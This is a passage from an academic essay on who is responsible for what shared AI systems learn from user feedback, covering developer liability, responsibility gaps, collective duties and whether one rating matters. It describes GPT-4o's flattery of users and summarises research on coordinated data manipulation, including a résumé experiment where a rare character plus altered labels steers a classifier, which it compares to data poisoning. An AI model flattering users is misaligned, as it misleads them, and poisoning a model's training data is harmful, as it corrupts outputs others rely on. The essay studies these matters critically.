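Users do benefit, however, from better answers and recommendations. And a charity that released a free chatbot would still be responsible for testing it, so profit cannot be the main reason developers are responsible. Profit matters more because it influences their choices. Kuaishou's preference for playing time as a signal suits a company that wants people to stay in its app. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) gives the example of chatbots that offer follow-up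 suggestions to keep people talking. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o release by saying that trial users liked the model, not that it would earn more. But a company that depends on satisfied customers has a motive to trust such a result too readily. This financial motive to overlook dangers is a reason to hold developers accountable for them.

Another argument for developer responsibility rests on who can prevent harm most cheaply, regardless of anyone's motives or faults. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should be just and should also minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, pay for it. That party then has an incentive to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.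 In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff changed the test slightly, asking who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer.

The developer is clearly better placed than users to correct most of what shared models learn. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users spent ten extra seconds a week making sure that their ratings did not reward flattery, together they would spend almost 14,000 hours a week, the working time of nearly 350 full-time employees. They also could not see how other people's ratings were affecting the model. OpenAI can write a test for flattery once and run it on every new model, and it can reduce the weight of the ratings without asking anybody to rate differently.

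If responsibility falls on whoever can most easily prevent the harm, it can sometimes fall on users. A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose can simply withhold her thumbs-up, whereas the developer would need experts to find the same error. Tay's attackers could have prevented the abuse even more easily, by not starting it. But holding them responsible would have required Microsoft or a court to track down a crowd of Twitter users, and the next crowd might not have heard about it, whereas Microsoft would be there the next time and able to act.

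Calabresi's test also does little to establish blame. It may be sensible to make a developer pay for a harm it took every reasonable care to avoid, simply because the developer can best reduce such harms in future. Critics who blame a developer have to show that it had enough knowledge and control, and according to one influential argument, it did not.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what learning machines do. He starts from the usual view that blame requires knowledge and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. If someone burns her house down while using a candle properly, she is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible,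 because candles are not supposed to do that.

A manufacturer cannot specify in a manual what a machine will do after it has learned something new. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic. One day the software leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer did not choose this behaviour and could not have predicted it, since the software had adjusted its own settings to the building. Inspecting the software would not have helped, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

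Matthias writes that as the programmer's influence shrinks, that of the operating environment grows, and this environment includes a potentially large number of users. No single user can predict or control what the machine learns either, so he attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine itself rather than to its users. Society must then give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which no person is responsible.

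The argument applies better to some products than to others. Matthias expected that useful machines would have to abandon the separation between training and operation, but most chatbots have largely kept it, because their weights do not change while people use them. OpenAI could have examined the finished GPT-4o update for as long as it liked before releasing it. Even Cursor tests each retrained version before release. Tay was much closer to what Matthias had in mind, as are recommenders such as ByteDance's, which learn within minutes. The developer of such a system cannot inspect everything it learns before the public sees the result, but can still limit what the system may learn and how fast.

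Testing cannot make a chatbot fully predictable, because no company can try every conversation that millions of people might have with it. Matthias's defenders can therefore argue that some harmful answers will always surprise even a careful developer.

### Releasing an unpredictable system

Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer of the lifts might still be responsible for selling them if it had not properly advertised their dangers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) go further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that others can legitimately hold a car company manager culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads if she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the people who develop the technology, because those people have less power over a company's decisions. The blame for an AI product would then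 fall mainly on the executives who approved its release, and less on the engineers who built it.

On this view, the company is to blame for deciding to release something unpredictable, not for failing to predict the particular harm. It controlled the release, since it could have waited, limited the product to volunteers or turned off the learning. It also had the relevant knowledge, because it knew how limited its predictions were. Statistical knowledge is often enough for responsibility, although Matthias rejects statistical predictions as an answer to the responsibility question because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. A drug company, for example, cannot tell which patient will suffer a rare side effect, yet it is responsible for judging whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

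This reply closes the responsibility gap when a developer released a system too early or too carelessly, as with Tay and GPT-4o. The gap remains when a developer took every reasonable precaution before releasing a worthwhile system. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, just as when a well-built bridge collapses. They think this is tolerable if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that this standard lets engineers decide how safe is safe enough. They compare it with medical negligence, where courts have become less willing to rely entirely on doctors' opinions of good practice. They also warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

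Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps are sometimes welcome. He is writing about tragic choices, where every option sacrifices something important, so it may be a relief to leave the decision to a machine. That may be true of some medical emergencies, but OpenAI faced no tragic choice when it decided whether to delay an update.

Other philosophers try to narrow the gap by looking at who supervises the machine. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots do not act on their own. *Instrumental Robots* explains his reasoning: such machines pursue goals under the supervision of an authority that can stop them, so they act together with their supervisors, and the search for who is responsible should start with those people. This reasoning fits AI developers well. OpenAI could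 watch how GPT-4o behaved across all its users and withdraw it in about a day, whereas a user can only end her own conversation. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that gaps can remain when many people are involved without any obvious collaboration among them. The people who rate a chatbot's answers fit this description, since most of them will never meet or agree on anything. De Jong's objection makes it hard to assign responsibility among the users, but it does much less to excuse the company that supervises the whole system.

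A developer can also have duties after a harm it is not to blame for. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a survey of the debate, associates him with a corrective, forward-looking form of responsibility. Even if nobody could have foreseen that a chatbot would flatter people, someone may still have a duty to correct it, and only the developer can. Nyholm and Lang, writing with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby about medical AI, accept that opaque systems create real gaps. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes for which they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy. This is a weaker safeguard than a duty, because a company can decline to volunteer.

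Recent writers still disagree about the responsibility gap, partly because of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) holds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, so it is hard to blame any one of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that large numbers of agents could soon act without any responsible party behind them, and suggests ways to hold either the agent or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. However, lack of complete control is a poor excuse for a developer that has a great deal of control. Drivers don't have complete control of their cars either, yet they are still held responsible for how they drive. Responsibility for an agent is hardest to assign when nobody can find its owner, which is rarely a problem with a popular chatbot or video app.

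*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the gap a "mirage." It argues that an AI system either has the capacity to be governed by norms or lacks it, with no halfway state. The paper concludes that current systems lack it and can bear no responsibility, so all of it falls on the people who design, deploy and operate them. The last step does not follow, because a falling tree bears no responsibility either, and sometimes nobody else does. AI products differ from trees in that a company built them and chose to release them, which returns the argument to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's point.

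### Do users have to fill the gap?

Even if developers cannot take all the blame for what a system learns, that does not justify giving the rest to users. Porter, Ryan, Habli and colleagues note that one practical response to responsibility gaps is to keep a human "in the loop" who can intervene. In other automated systems, the nearest operator may then unfairly absorb the blame for failures that she could barely understand or control. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers has even less control, because she cannot intervene at all. Blaming her would give people someone to be angry with without supplying the missing knowledge and control.

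A careful release still leaves a need for explanation, correction and perhaps compensation. The developer can provide all three, and the only help it needs from users is information. OpenAI, for example, relied partly on user feedback when it noticed the flattery. But a complaint is equally informative whether or not the user had a duty to make it.

Users might still share responsibility even though they are not needed to fill a responsibility gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a shortage. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to walk away as if the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an answer, even if he can only say that he took care and is sorry. Kiener generalises that people are answerable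 for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they were at fault.

Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither factor would have caused the crash alone. Both people are answerable for the whole crash, not half each. He adopts Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not a pie, so one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

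This shows that developer responsibility does not exclude user responsibility. But Kiener's condition may not cover people who rate chatbots. Dan had an obligation to keep his car safe to drive. A user who rated a kind answer highly was obliged, at most, not to reward what she knew to be false or dangerous, and she met that obligation. Kiener, however, assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. If that obligation extends to rating answers, millions of people might owe an explanation for one update that made a chatbot flattering.

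He recognises that this would be unworkable, and that picking out a few people arbitrarily would be unjust. But he also suggests that someone more responsible may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach that person first. Starting with the developer is therefore not arbitrary, because it made the decisions that turned scattered ratings into a product. If people were listed by how responsible they are, those who attacked Tay would come soon after Microsoft, while those who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up would hardly appear.

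Maitra and colleagues have a practical worry about drawing up such a list. They do not deny that users bear some responsibility, and they think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI. But they argue that public debate can cover only so much, so talk of individual virtue tends to crowd out demands on companies and governments. They cite studies of the climate debate, where each kind of talk often displaces the other. This is a reason to be careful about emphasis, but it is not evidence that users owe nothing. Still, the risk is real when a company's remedy relies on users to act. After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI promised to correct its training and tests, but also to let people choose between several default personalities for ChatGPT. A user who picks a blunter one may protect herself from flattery, but users who do not know they are being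 flattered have no reason to change the setting and still depend on what OpenAI does with everyone's ratings.

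## The case that responsibility is collective

When many people contribute to an outcome, each may have done so little that blaming any one of them seems unfair. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, whose policies often pass through many offices before they cause harm. The problem differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises because learning machines are unpredictable. Even if engineers could predict a recommender perfectly, it could still be hard to say who was responsible for what it learned.

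For example, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, trained a version of the streaming service Deezer's music recommender on nearly a million Spotify playlists. It gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of artists. Songs that already appeared in many playlists received more than their share, and many rare songs received none. The listeners who made the playlists were only collecting songs they liked, and the engineers who build such systems are mostly trying to predict what people will enjoy. Probably nobody wanted to keep new musicians from being heard. No single listener could have prevented this outcome, and a company that started recommending obscure songs might lose customers to a rival that did not.

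On the collective view, everyone who helps produce an outcome shares responsibility for it, and they have to change it together. This view does not fit every failure. For example, many people's ratings went into the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it is fairly clear that OpenAI made the decisions that mattered.

### A shared duty without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known version of this view, the social connection model, in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), using the campaign against sweatshops as her example. Activists had asked shoppers to take responsibility for conditions in distant clothing factories, which many people found absurd because they blamed the factories' owners and managers. Young agreed that shoppers were not to blame, but thought they were still connected to the workers. She describes how the American retailer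 J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which organised subcontracting factories and people working at home. Small firms near the bottom of such a chain often barely stay solvent, so even a well-meaning factory owner may have little room to raise wages.

Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when the combined actions of people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or abundance. Most participants are pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules. They are responsible in the sense that they help cause the injustice, though they neither directed nor intended it, and their duty is to work with others to change the process. Buddeberg (2026) explains in *Shared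 Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that Young meant her model to complement ordinary liability, not replace it. A factory boss who beats workers is still to blame, and so is a developer that releases a product carelessly.

In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) applies Young's ideas to users of digital services. Their combined data allow companies to build models that affect everyone, including people who avoid the services, and no single user can stop this by leaving. He calls users a "serial collectivity," a term Young took from Jean-Paul Sartre for people who behave in parallel without a shared aim, like strangers waiting for the same bus. He wants users to become a real collective, mainly to demand strict regulation of the technology industry.

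Mühlhoff also denies that the result is a sum of individual contributions, because a crowd is more than its members added together. This is only partly true of the systems described earlier. Each heart did add a little to what Meta's reward model learned, but the chatbot's early goodbyes did not come from adding up users' wishes. That is probably enough to support his conclusion that singling out particular users makes no sense.

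He gives a stronger reason for joint action, which is that some errors produce no feedback. A dating site can learn from the couples it introduces, but it learns almost nothing about pairs it wrongly kept apart. If its matching is racially biased, even the most conscientious users cannot correct the bias, because they cannot rate matches they never saw. Somebody would have to make the company look for the missing matches, for example by introducing some pairs at random.

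Young's social connection model covers only some of what users teach AI systems, because it applies to structural injustice, which by her definition puts a large group under threat of domination or deprivation. A chatbot that praises everyone's poems may be bad for its users, but it does not threaten them in this way. Biased hiring software might, and a recommender that makes it harder for most musicians to earn a living is a debatable case.

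### Who owes how much

People can share a duty without owing equal parts of it. In the later journal version of her essay, Young (2006) gave four grounds for deciding who should do more: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Power is influence over the process, and a developer has far more than any user. Privilege means benefiting from the process, and Young thought that people who benefit can usually change their habits without much hardship. A streaming service's recommender benefits the service's owners and the stars whose songs it favours. Less obviously, it also benefits listeners with mainstream tastes, because it serves them well.

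Young also gave a share of the responsibility to the people whom the process harms, since they usually have the greatest interest in changing it. She thought that sweatshop workers should take part in campaigns on their behalf, because outsiders may misjudge what would help them. By this reasoning, new musicians would have a duty to press for better recommendations. Young's kind of duty does not imply that they did anything wrong, though it may seem harsh to give people duties because they are badly off. A developer can have an interest in keeping things as they are, since a recommender that keeps people listening makes money whoever the artists are.

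People have collective ability when they can act through an existing organisation, such as a union, a university or an AI developer. ChatGPT's users have no membership list and no easy way to contact each other. Musicians are better placed to act together, and more than 28,000 artists have signed "Justice at Spotify," a campaign by the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers.

Responsibility based on power and collective ability therefore falls mainly on developers, and responsibility based on interest falls on the people a system harms. An ordinary listener has a little power, collective ability and interest, and perhaps some privilege. Her share of the responsibility might be to support the musicians' campaign or a law that requires platforms to explain their recommendations, but she would not have to monitor her own listening. Young's duties for users are political, unlike De Kai's, which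 are mostly to click well.

### Why careful feedback is scarce

Users could also try to improve a system by giving better feedback, but they would face a collective action problem. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot that learns from their ratings. Rating carefully takes each person 1 unit of effort, and one person's careful ratings improve the chatbot by an amount worth 0.01 units of effort to every user. Her ratings are then worth 10 units in total, but only 0.01 units of that go to her, which is less than the 1 unit of effort she put in.

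| Other users who rate carefully | Her result if she rates carefully | Her result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 999 | 9.00 | 9.99 |

She is better off by 0.99 if she does not bother, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, everyone ends up with 0 when they could all have had 9.

An agreement could help. If 200 users promise to rate carefully on condition that the rest of the group does too, each of them gains 2 and loses 1. The other 800 also gain 2, without rating carefully. Members of any group larger than 100 would be better off than before. The developer could also help by making careful rating easier or by paying users to do it. Even without any organisation, modest concern for others could be enough. If a user cares about each stranger's gain a tenth as much as about her own, careful rating is worth about 1.01 to her, slightly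 more than the 1 she loses. All of this assumes that one person's ratings make a small but real difference, which is disputed.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, adapt a classic model by the economist Mancur Olson to groups that try to influence AI systems. Joining the group has a cost c. Members receive a benefit S, which grows with the size of the group, and outsiders receive a fraction γ of it. A self-interested person joins only if S − c is greater than γS, which means S must exceed c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, S has to exceed 0.6. Once the group is large enough for S to pass that level, everyone has a reason to join, so an organiser needs to subsidise only the early members. In the chatbot example, however, outsiders get the whole benefit (γ = 1), so a self-interested person would never join, however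 large the benefit. Groups form more easily when they can keep some of the benefit for their members.

### Steering a model together

Hardt and colleagues mainly ask how large a group must be to change what a model learns. They imagine a company that trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels to examples, on data from a large population. A fraction α of the people agree to alter their data in the same way, so a share α of the training data is altered and the rest is ordinary.

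Suppose the members are freelancers who want the program to label their résumés "database administrator." Each adds an inconspicuous signal to her résumé, such as an unusual dash, and changes the label on her training example to the one the group wants. S(α) is now the probability that the trained program gives this label to a randomly chosen résumé once someone adds the signal to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that

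S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

Here ξ (xi) is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ (delta) measures how strongly ordinary data favour a different label when the signal is present. It is the largest gap, across all examples with the signal, between the probability of the likeliest label and the probability of the group's label, and is at most 1. ε (epsilon) measures how far the program falls short of the best possible classifier for its training data.

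Small groups can succeed because the best classifier gives each example the label most common among training examples like it. If hardly anyone else uses the dash, nearly all the training examples with a dash come from the group, so the classifier gives examples with a dash the group's label. Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary résumés contains the dash, Δ is 1 and ε is 0. A group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population then has at least a 90% chance of success. If the dash is ten times as common, the guaranteed minimum for the same group falls to almost zero.

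To test this, the team used nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with computing skills. Fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the training data, were consistently enough to control the model's answers. When members could change only the text, not the labels, the group needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that had the target skill, and even then it could not reliably make that skill the model's top choice.

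The playlist study is closer to what ordinary fans could do. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated campaigns in which each member adds the same new song to a playlist. Always adding it at the same position had almost no effect. Placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist worked better. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so a single insertion can be enough to teach the recommender what follows it. When 0.02% of playlists took part, the recommender suggested the new song about 23 times as often as its share of the training playlists would imply, or in roughly one in 220 recommendation lists. When a group of that size placed the song at random, it had no effect. At best, a tiny group could get its song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the training data.

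Fans would not need inside information to do this. They would have to know which songs are rare, but they could estimate that from Spotify's public streaming counts. In a simulation, a group with 1% of the playlists used those counts to achieve over 85% of the possible effect. But fans would also have to recruit members and outlast any countermeasures by the platform, and a simulation cannot test whether they could.

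Some real campaigns work on the same principle. Hardt and colleagues mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the platform's algorithm does not promote the originals. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions #DeclineNow, in which couriers for the delivery company DoorDash urged each other to turn down badly paid orders.

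Later research has found several ways such efforts can fail. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* reports that a group's success depends heavily on the training method the company chooses. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, usually by adding random noise during training. According to Battiloro and colleagues, differential privacy can impede collective action, so protecting people individually may make them less effective as a group.

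Groups can also reduce each other's success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from almost 100% to nearly 25% when a second group tried to influence the same system. Battiloro and colleagues have since worked out minimum success rates for any number of groups. A group's own data raise its minimum, while data from ordinary users and other groups lower it if they attach a different label to the same signal. Groups with compatible aims can therefore help each other. A group can calculate a cautious version of its minimum even if it knows nothing about the others' plans.

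All these campaigns work only if the company trains on the altered data, which users often cannot ensure. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) proposes a method that does not require this. Users pool their queries to build a rough copy of the company's model, then use the copy to find small changes to their inputs that correct the real model's mistakes.

Users would find it much harder to make a chatbot more honest than to plant a rare dash. The dash works because almost nobody else uses it, but many people already reward flattery. As a rough comparison, suppose that 20% of ordinary examples resemble the ones the group wants to influence, and that they favour the opposite verdict by a margin of 0.5. Hardt and colleagues' formula would then guarantee 90% success only to a group containing half of all users. A smaller group might still succeed, but these experiments provide little reason to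 be confident that it would.

### Groups with selfish aims

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial," because people who coordinate their data are legitimately pursuing their own interests. They acknowledge that the techniques resemble data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The difference matters in the résumé experiment because, if the trick worked on a real platform, an employer looking for a database administrator might hire someone unqualified because of a dash in their résumé, and a qualified freelancer might lose the job.

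The playlist campaigns seem more innocent. Even when a group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, its song displaced one the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases. The losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity, and members' own recommendations did not get worse. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the same strategies to become still more dominant, as could individuals who control many playlists. They measured only one campaign at a time. If thousands of fan clubs did the same thing, the small losses could add up. On the collective view, people should take small losses seriously when they have many causes.

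Tay's attackers were organised users too, so organisation gives users more power without improving their aims. Buddeberg argues that people should be able to justify their actions to everyone they affect, which suggests a useful test. Fans of an unknown singer could explain their campaign openly and still hope to succeed, but the freelancers' trick would stop working as soon as employers heard about it.

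### Strikes and unions

Users can also pressure a developer to change the system itself. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues call this data leverage and describe it, in a passage that Hardt and colleagues quote, as "reducing, stopping, redirecting, or otherwise manipulating data contributions." In a data strike, for example, users withhold their data or delete what they have supplied, so that the product gets worse and the company has a reason to negotiate. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems in 2019 and concluded that they could be effective.

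A strike worsens recommendations even for people who did not join. It may also come too late, since deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. Strikers also face the same problem as careful raters, since everyone gains from a successful strike whether or not they took part.

A data union could make this easier. It would bargain over its members' data much as a trade union bargains over pay, giving users the collective ability they now lack. If it won payments for members only, people would have a selfish reason to join. But members might then settle for money, and selling their ratings at a good price would not necessarily make the chatbot more honest with anyone else.

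### Personal habits and systemic reform

Some writers think asking individuals to behave better can do harm. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that their field had concentrated too much on helping people make better choices within existing rules. In their view, this had drawn attention and support away from changing the rules, which suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which helped popularise the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Maitra and colleagues have the same worry about AI. They give the example of Taylor Swift's fans, who criticised her for allegedly using AI in a music video.

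The evidence from climate policy is mixed. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found in 2019 that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers made clear that the nudge would achieve little and that the tax would cost less than people feared. Sparkman, Attari and Weber, however, reported in 2021 that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it.

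These experiments suggest that the main danger is overselling what individuals can do. If a company told users that their thumbs-down would stop its chatbot from flattering people, those users might see less need for regulation. Telling them that honest ratings help a little and that the company still has to test its models would probably do less harm. This is only an inference from climate policy, though, and people may think differently about AI.

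Mühlhoff opposes leaving the problem to individual consumers, and criticises governments for relying on nudges. But he also warns that people who hear only that the system must change may decide that politicians have to solve the problem and that nothing they do online matters. He therefore wants to address people as citizens who can campaign and vote, not just as consumers.

### A duty of everyone and no one

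A duty shared by all users may not bind any of them in practice, because each can wait for the others to act. If nobody does, it is hard to say who has failed.

The philosopher Virginia Held discussed a similar problem in 1970. She imagined strangers on a train who watch one passenger attack another, when several of them together could easily stop him. Held argued that even an unorganised group can be responsible for failing to act if it is obvious what its members should do. If it is not obvious, they can be responsible for failing to organise. This seems right about the train, where the passengers can see the victim and each other. But ChatGPT's users cannot see each other or anyone who is harmed, and it is far from obvious what they should do together.

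Buddeberg takes a better answer from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who argues that everyone shares responsibility for raising problems in public discussion and for making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. The European Union's AI Office is one of her examples of an institution with such a task. Ordinary people's duty is then fairly small but has a clear purpose, which is to help create definite duties for someone else. For example, once a regulator has the job of inspecting recommender systems, everyone knows whom to criticise if the inspections don't happen.

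Young thought that people who neglect a shared duty deserve criticism but not blame. In her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too lightly, because someone who keeps ignoring a duty about the future eventually has a past failure to answer for. Nussbaum is probably right, but her point applies to few ordinary users, who have rarely had a realistic chance to act together. It applies much more to a regulator that never uses its powers, or to a developer that knows its system is treating people unfairly and for years refuses to let outsiders examine it.

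## Can one person's feedback change a shared model?

A user might argue that she has no duty to rate answers carefully. The only reason to take care, she could say, is that ratings affect the answers other people get from a shared model. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so those answers will be the same whatever she clicks, even if users as a group could improve them. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the inefficacy objection. It challenges both De Kai's programme and the much smaller duty not to reward answers one knows to be false or dangerous.

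Most of the debate concerns climate change, meat and voting. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds the same problem wherever enough people could prevent serious harm by choosing differently, but no single choice seems to matter. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considers a range of moral principles and concludes that none obliges individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, so even driving a fuel-hungry car for fun breaks no duty. He still allows that refraining is morally better and deserves praise. Applied to chatbots, his position would be that rating responses carefully is good but not required.

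### A small chance of a large effect

Even a tiny chance can matter if a great deal depends on it. In an example from Parfit (1981), *Correspondence*, a voter has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and there are 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of her vote is twice what the average American would gain if the better candidate won. If she cares about everyone equally, she should vote as long as that average gain is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, added that nuclear engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk would soon cause a catastrophe, because there are many reactors and each has many components.

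In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) used this idea to build a general reply to the inefficacy objection. Buying one chicken seems to have no effect on farms, because no butcher orders a replacement for each bird. But suppose the butcher orders 25 more for every 25 he sells. There is then a 1 in 25 chance that an extra order depends on the shopper's purchase, and that order makes 25 more chickens suffer. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird. The order size doesn't change this result, because a larger order is less likely to depend on her purchase but does more harm.

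Each rating may seem to change a model's weights too little for anyone to notice. Kagan argues that such changes can't add up to a harm unless some of them make a noticeable difference. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current very slightly. The victim says he feels no pain when all the switches are off and pain when all are on. If his answer never changed from one switch to the next, it could not have changed by the end, so at least one switch must make a difference he can report.

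In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) reports that Nefsky finds arguments of this kind unconvincing. The dispute is partly about vague boundaries and how reliably people report their experiences. These issues matter less for text than for pain, because an answer either contains a flattering sentence or does not. If a million ratings turn an honest answer into a flattering one, then at some point adding a single rating changed the wording.

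### A million ratings

The strength of Kagan's argument depends on what a user knows about everyone else. Suppose a million people independently rate a trial version of a chatbot, and the developer will release it if more than half of the ratings favour it. Releasing it would waste one minute for each of a million users. Ana, whose business plans it has praised, is about to add one more thumbs-up. Her rating changes the outcome only if the other ratings are split 500,000 to 500,000.

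If each of the other raters is equally likely to favour or oppose the new version, the chance of a tie among n of them is about √(2/(πn)). For a million raters this is about 0.0008, or one in 1,250. The chance is fairly high because the number in favour will usually fall within 1,000 of half a million. Since a million minutes are at stake, the expected loss from Ana's click is about 800 minutes of other people's time.

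If each of the others has a 52% chance of favouring the new version, about 520,000 of them will favour it, and a tie would be 40 standard deviations away. The probability of a tie has about 350 zeros after the decimal point before any other digit, so the expected harm from Ana's click is effectively zero.

Kagan's version of the argument applies to a third situation, in which Ana knows nothing about the others and every total from 0 to 1,000,000 seems equally likely to her. The chance of a tie is then 1 in 1,000,001. The expected harm from her click is about one minute, which is also the total harm divided by the number of raters.

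| What Ana knows about the other raters | Chance that her rating decides | Expected cost of her thumbs-up to others |
|---|---|---|
| They are evenly split | about 1 in 1,250 | about 800 minutes |
| Between 45% and 55% are in favour, all shares equally likely | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10 minutes |
| Nothing | about 1 in a million | about 1 minute |
| 52% are in favour | effectively zero | effectively zero |

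Kagan accepts that his argument fails for someone who knows her act will make no difference. If a shopper had proof that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, she would know that her purchase would be the 67th and would trigger nothing. Ana could know the same about her feedback from a reliable poll showing 52% approval.

She has no such poll, but she may have good reason to think a pleasant new version will win easily. Real ratings are also less independent than the example assumes. A news story about flattering chatbots might change thousands of ratings at once. This makes the total harder to predict, which lowers the chance of a tie when opinion is evenly split and raises it when one side is ahead.

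### Filters, weights and release tests

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to defeat Kagan's argument. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could in principle take him past 18,000, but anyone who knows his business knows that this will practically never happen. The unsold shirts act as a buffer between the buyer and the printing press. Budolfson thinks that a buffer's reliability matters more than its size, and that the meat trade has reliable buffers at every stage.

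If a developer's filter keeps only the first few ratings from each account, any further ratings from that account have no effect. Random selection, by contrast, leaves a rating's expected effect about the same. If a developer trains on a random tenth of ratings, each rating is ten times less likely to be used, but each selected rating has roughly ten times as much influence.

Giving ratings a low weight can also protect a model. As long as honest answers score clearly higher than flattering ones once all the signals are combined, no single rating can reverse the order. If the scores are nearly equal, a very small change could reverse it.

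Release tests resemble Richard's threshold most closely, because a new version either passes or fails. One person's ratings can affect that decision only if the version is close to the passing mark. But a test protects users only from the problems it measures, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

However, a released model's behaviour can vary by much smaller steps than Richard's print runs. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, according to probabilities that training adjusts. Suppose one rating raises the chance that an answer includes a flattering sentence by one in a billion, and the chatbot writes ten billion answers before the developer replaces it. On average, the rating would produce ten more flattering answers, although nobody could tell which ones. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be far smaller, but the example shows that an effect can be undetectable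 without being zero.

One extra rating might also change a training run unpredictably, just as a small disturbance in the atmosphere can eventually move a storm. The philosopher John Broome uses such chaotic effects to argue that individual emissions matter. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, replies that these effects are as likely to do good as harm, so the expected benefits and harms cancel out. The same reply works for ratings. Only an effect with a predictable direction, such as rewards for flattery making the model flatter more, gives Ana a reason to choose one button over another.

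### Helping without making the difference

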